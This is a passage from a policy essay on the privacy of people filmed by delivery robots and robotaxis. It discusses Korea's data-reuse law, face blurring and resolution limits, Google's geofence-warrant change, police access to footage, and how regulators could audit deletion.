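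In August the National Assembly made such permissions a regular part of the law. Companies will be able to reuse lawfully collected personal data for AI development if the privacy regulator approves (PIPC, *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly*, 2026). Min (2026), in *Trusting the regulator, not the rules*, lists four conditions: anonymised or pseudonymised data must not be enough, safeguards must be in place, the purpose must include some public or social benefit, and the risk of unfair infringement must be markedly low. The law takes effect six months after promulgation, so in 2027.

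An official who must give approval beforehand is a better check than a company that weighs its own interests against a stranger's. Min objects that requiring approval moves the decision from rules to a regulator whom nobody clearly supervises. That worry is fair, especially as the regulator plans quicker reviews for cases like those it has already approved.

The regulator should also be wary of safety arguments that are really about saving time or money. Asia Business Daily's *Government Unveils Measures to Strengthen Autonomous Vehicle Industry* reports that when the government loosened the rules in November 2025, the head of SWM, which runs robotaxis in Seoul, welcomed the time his company would save by no longer pseudonymising data. The regulator could reasonably require an applicant to show how much worse its software performs when it trains on artificial faces.

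### Capturing less detail

Besides promising to delete pictures by a set date and use them only for stated purposes, a company can build its robots so that they never create revealing pictures, or never send them off the machine.

With on-device processing, software on the robot turns each frame into a short description, such as "pedestrian, three metres, moving left", and discards the frame. Nobody can run face search on that description. The software should choose from a fixed list of labels, since a model that writes freely could also describe a clinic in the background. Discarding frames makes accidents harder to investigate. If the log shows no pedestrian but a woman has a broken wrist, investigators need a picture to find out what the robot missed. The automatic clip of each collision would also provide that picture.

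To blur faces, one program finds them in each frame and another scrambles the pixels there. The first step is usually the weaker one. Suppose the first program finds 99% of faces, its misses are independent, and the man is in view for four seconds at ten frames a second. There is then a 33% chance that at least one of the 40 frames leaves his face unblurred. But the program tends to miss faces that are turned away or badly lit, which are also harder to recognise, so the risk of someone recognising him is lower. Blurring his face in every frame between two frames where the program found it reduces the risk further.

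Blurred faces can be recognisable too. In 2016 Richard McPherson, Reza Shokri and Vitaly Shmatikov trained neural networks on blurred and pixelated pictures of 530 people, and the networks could often pick out the right person. Choosing among 530 people is easier than identifying a stranger in a city, but anyone who suspects that a particular man visits the clinic has far fewer people to consider. Filling the face with a solid colour is safer than blurring it.

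The effect of low resolution is easier to calculate. The European standard for video surveillance, EN 62676-4, measures detail in pixels per metre at the distance of the person. A viewer needs about 25 to tell that someone is there and about 250 to identify a stranger. A picture *W* pixels wide, from a lens covering an angle *θ*, gives *W* / (2*d* · tan(*θ*/2)) pixels per metre at distance *d*. For a lens that covers 90 degrees, the results are:

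| Picture width | A viewer can identify people within | A viewer can detect people out to |
|---|---|---|
| 320 pixels | 0.6 m | 6 m |
| 640 pixels | 1.3 m | 13 m |
| 1,920 pixels | 3.8 m | 38 m |

A robot at walking pace can stop within a metre or two, so 640 pixels would be plenty to see that someone is in the way. A car at 30 miles an hour needs about 23 metres to stop, so it needs a much sharper picture. The thresholds are for human viewers, and software may do better or worse. The table also shows why low resolution is not enough to prevent recognition on a narrow pavement, where the robot passes within a metre of people's faces. Starship deals with this partly by aiming some cameras at knee level and below. It does not report how often people remain recognisable in its footage.

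Depth sensors such as LiDAR would miss the clinic's sign, but they also miss the colour of a traffic light, so a robot that crosses roads needs at least one ordinary camera. LiDAR doesn't guarantee anonymity either. In 2023 Chuanfu Shen, Chao Fan and colleagues showed that software could usually pick the right person out of about a thousand from LiDAR recordings of how they walked.

### How Google made itself unable to answer

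Google's handling of Location History, the record at issue in *Chatrie*, shows how much a design change can do. Google used to keep the record on its own servers. According to the Supreme Court, it received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Google told the justices that it had objected to over 3,000 of the warrants on constitutional grounds.

Since Google moved location records onto users' devices in July 2025, its lawyers no longer have to contest geofence warrants for them, and users don't have to rely on a judge to reject a bad one. Tech Newsday's *Google dumps location data to reduce “geofence warrant”s* reports that Apple received only 13 geofence warrants in the first half of 2022 because it did not store such data.

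Because of the change, police lost a tool that had sometimes found suspects when nothing else could. Users who replaced their phones without turning on the backup lost years of their own travel records, as a writer for 9to5Google found out.

It was also voluntary, and Google's record on voluntary promises is mixed. In July 2022 Google said it would delete visits to sensitive places, including addiction treatment centres, from users' histories. EPIC's *Google's location data policy update* reports that privacy groups asked the Federal Trade Commission to act because Google had not kept its 2022 promises. The Record adds that some other technology companies have not changed their practices.

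A delivery company could not get the same result by moving footage from its servers to its robots. Google gave people control of the records that described them, but a robot's hard drive belongs to the company, which can read it at any time, and police with a warrant can seize it. For the man outside the clinic, the nearest equivalent is a robot that keeps no record of him.

### When the police ask

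Police already get footage from these machines. In 2023 several people tried to steal a Serve robot in Hollywood. Serve reported it, detectives asked for the video before the company deleted it, and the case ended in convictions. 404 Media's *Serve food delivery robots are feeding camera footage to the LAPD* published emails in which a detective wrote that "more crimes are solved when there is a partnership". Police have also used video from Waymo cars that were near hit-and-runs, according to FindLaw. In San Mateo, California, officers waited for video from inside a Waymo before deciding whether to charge teenage passengers with offenses such as underage drinking.

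Nobody outside the companies knows how often police obtain their footage. Motor1's *Woman Gets In A Waymo—Then The Car Starts Interrogating Her* cites a count of at least nine search warrants for Waymo footage in San Francisco and Arizona, and notes that gag orders often accompany them.

Companies differ on when they will hand over data. Techdirt's *Waymo Tells Cops* reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, has said the company will challenge, limit or reject requests that lack a valid legal process. Serve promises to hand over robot data only in response to valid legal process. Starship may share limited data to prevent or detect crime, subject to the law and its own policy. Coco (2022) reserved the right to share data with police investigating crimes against the company.

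The case for handing over footage is strongest from the victim's side. If a driver hits a cyclist outside the clinic and speeds off, a passing robot may be the only witness. Its video could also clear a suspect, as other footage might have cleared Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested. Most people would think badly of a pedestrian who had filmed the crash and refused to show it to anyone without a court order.

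That comparison does not extend to requests for footage of everyone at the clinic's door or every sighting of one man. A judge can ask why the police want the footage and cut a request for a whole day down to ten minutes. If a company volunteers footage, no judge reviews the handover, and the police can get what the Constitution might stop them from taking. This already happens with fixed cameras. Norfolk's police can also use data from 43 plate readers that belong to others, some of whom chose to share it.

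There is also a business reason for a warrant rule. People set fire to Waymo cars during protests in Los Angeles in 2025. Patients may avoid streets with robots if they think the police are using the robots to watch them.

If video is deleted after a short period, it may be gone before a judge signs a warrant. The company can prevent this by setting a clip aside as soon as the police ask and releasing it only when the warrant arrives. An exception would cover emergencies, such as an abduction in progress, when there is no time to wait for a warrant. A company could also report crimes against itself, as any shop does, provided it sent only the frames that show the crime.

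A warrant rule also has limits, since judges signed most of the 11,000 geofence warrants that Google received in one year. It works best when the company holds little data.

### Remote workers, employees and thieves

Police have to ask for footage, but people who work for the operator may see it as part of their job. In 2022 Coco described a "pilot" who watched each robot's video live, and said that staff might view it again later. Serve's Australian addendum lists Mexico, the Philippines and Colombia as places where its contractors or sister companies support the robots, including by remote operation. People filmed on an Australian pavement would find it hard to enforce their rights in those countries.

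Starship sends its remote assistants only a lower-resolution feed that obscures people's identities, and stops the feed once the robot is on its way. Remote staff sometimes need more detail. In City AM's *How do you teach a robotaxi London?*, a Waymo representative describes a car asking a remote operator whether the person waving it through a red light has the authority to do so. The operator has to see a uniform and a gesture to answer, but the software could still hide the face.

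Both employees and outsiders can misuse stored footage. Reuters reported in 2023 that Tesla workers had shared private and embarrassing videos from customers' cars on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. In March 2021, hackers broke into the systems of Verkada, a security-camera company, and could watch about 150,000 cameras, including some in hospitals and clinics. Access logs, separate permissions for each clip and encryption make such incidents less likely, but a company has to keep preventing them for as long as it holds a large archive.

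Laws that require companies to tell people about breaches do little for bystanders. Serve promises to notify affected people in Australia if a breach is likely to cause them serious harm, but it says it does not try to identify anyone in its footage, so it would not know how to contact the man at the clinic. At best, it could publicly announce the streets and dates the footage covered.

### Who could check

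Passers-by and customers cannot see whether a company deletes its footage, so someone else has to check. Virginia's plate-reader law shows how a legislature can make that possible. Agencies must record who made each search, when, for what, and under which case number. They keep these records for two years, audit themselves at least every 30 days and report each year to the state police. Deliberate misuse is a crime. Prosecutors cannot use evidence that officers obtain by breaking the rules about permitted purposes or data sharing, so defence lawyers have a reason to read the records.

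Journalists have already used these records to count questionable searches, though the records did not prevent them. WHRO (2026) analysed 200,000 searches from July to October 2025 and found that officers often gave broad or vague reasons. It also found that Virginia agencies had shared data with 800 agencies in other states, apparently against the new law. WMRA (2025) had earlier found nearly 3,000 searches that mentioned terms such as "ICE", "immigration" or "deportee". The same statute exempts the records from Virginia's freedom of information law, which will make it harder for outsiders to repeat these analyses.

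No such duty applies to a delivery company's footage in Virginia, since the law covers only police use of plate readers. In Britain, *In use monitoring of AVs Data Privacy*, from the transport research organisation TRL, proposes that operators of low-speed automated vehicles keep a register of each type of data they gather, whether it could identify people and how long they keep it. A regulator could demand the register at any time. The regulator could then see whether a policy was missing, but would need an inspection to find a false entry.

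Inspectors could test whether a company is still deleting footage on schedule. One of them would walk past a robot at a known time and place, wait until the stated deletion date had passed, and then use the regulator's powers to search the company's servers and backups for the clip. Repeating this in several cities would cost little. The test works only if the company has named a deletion date.
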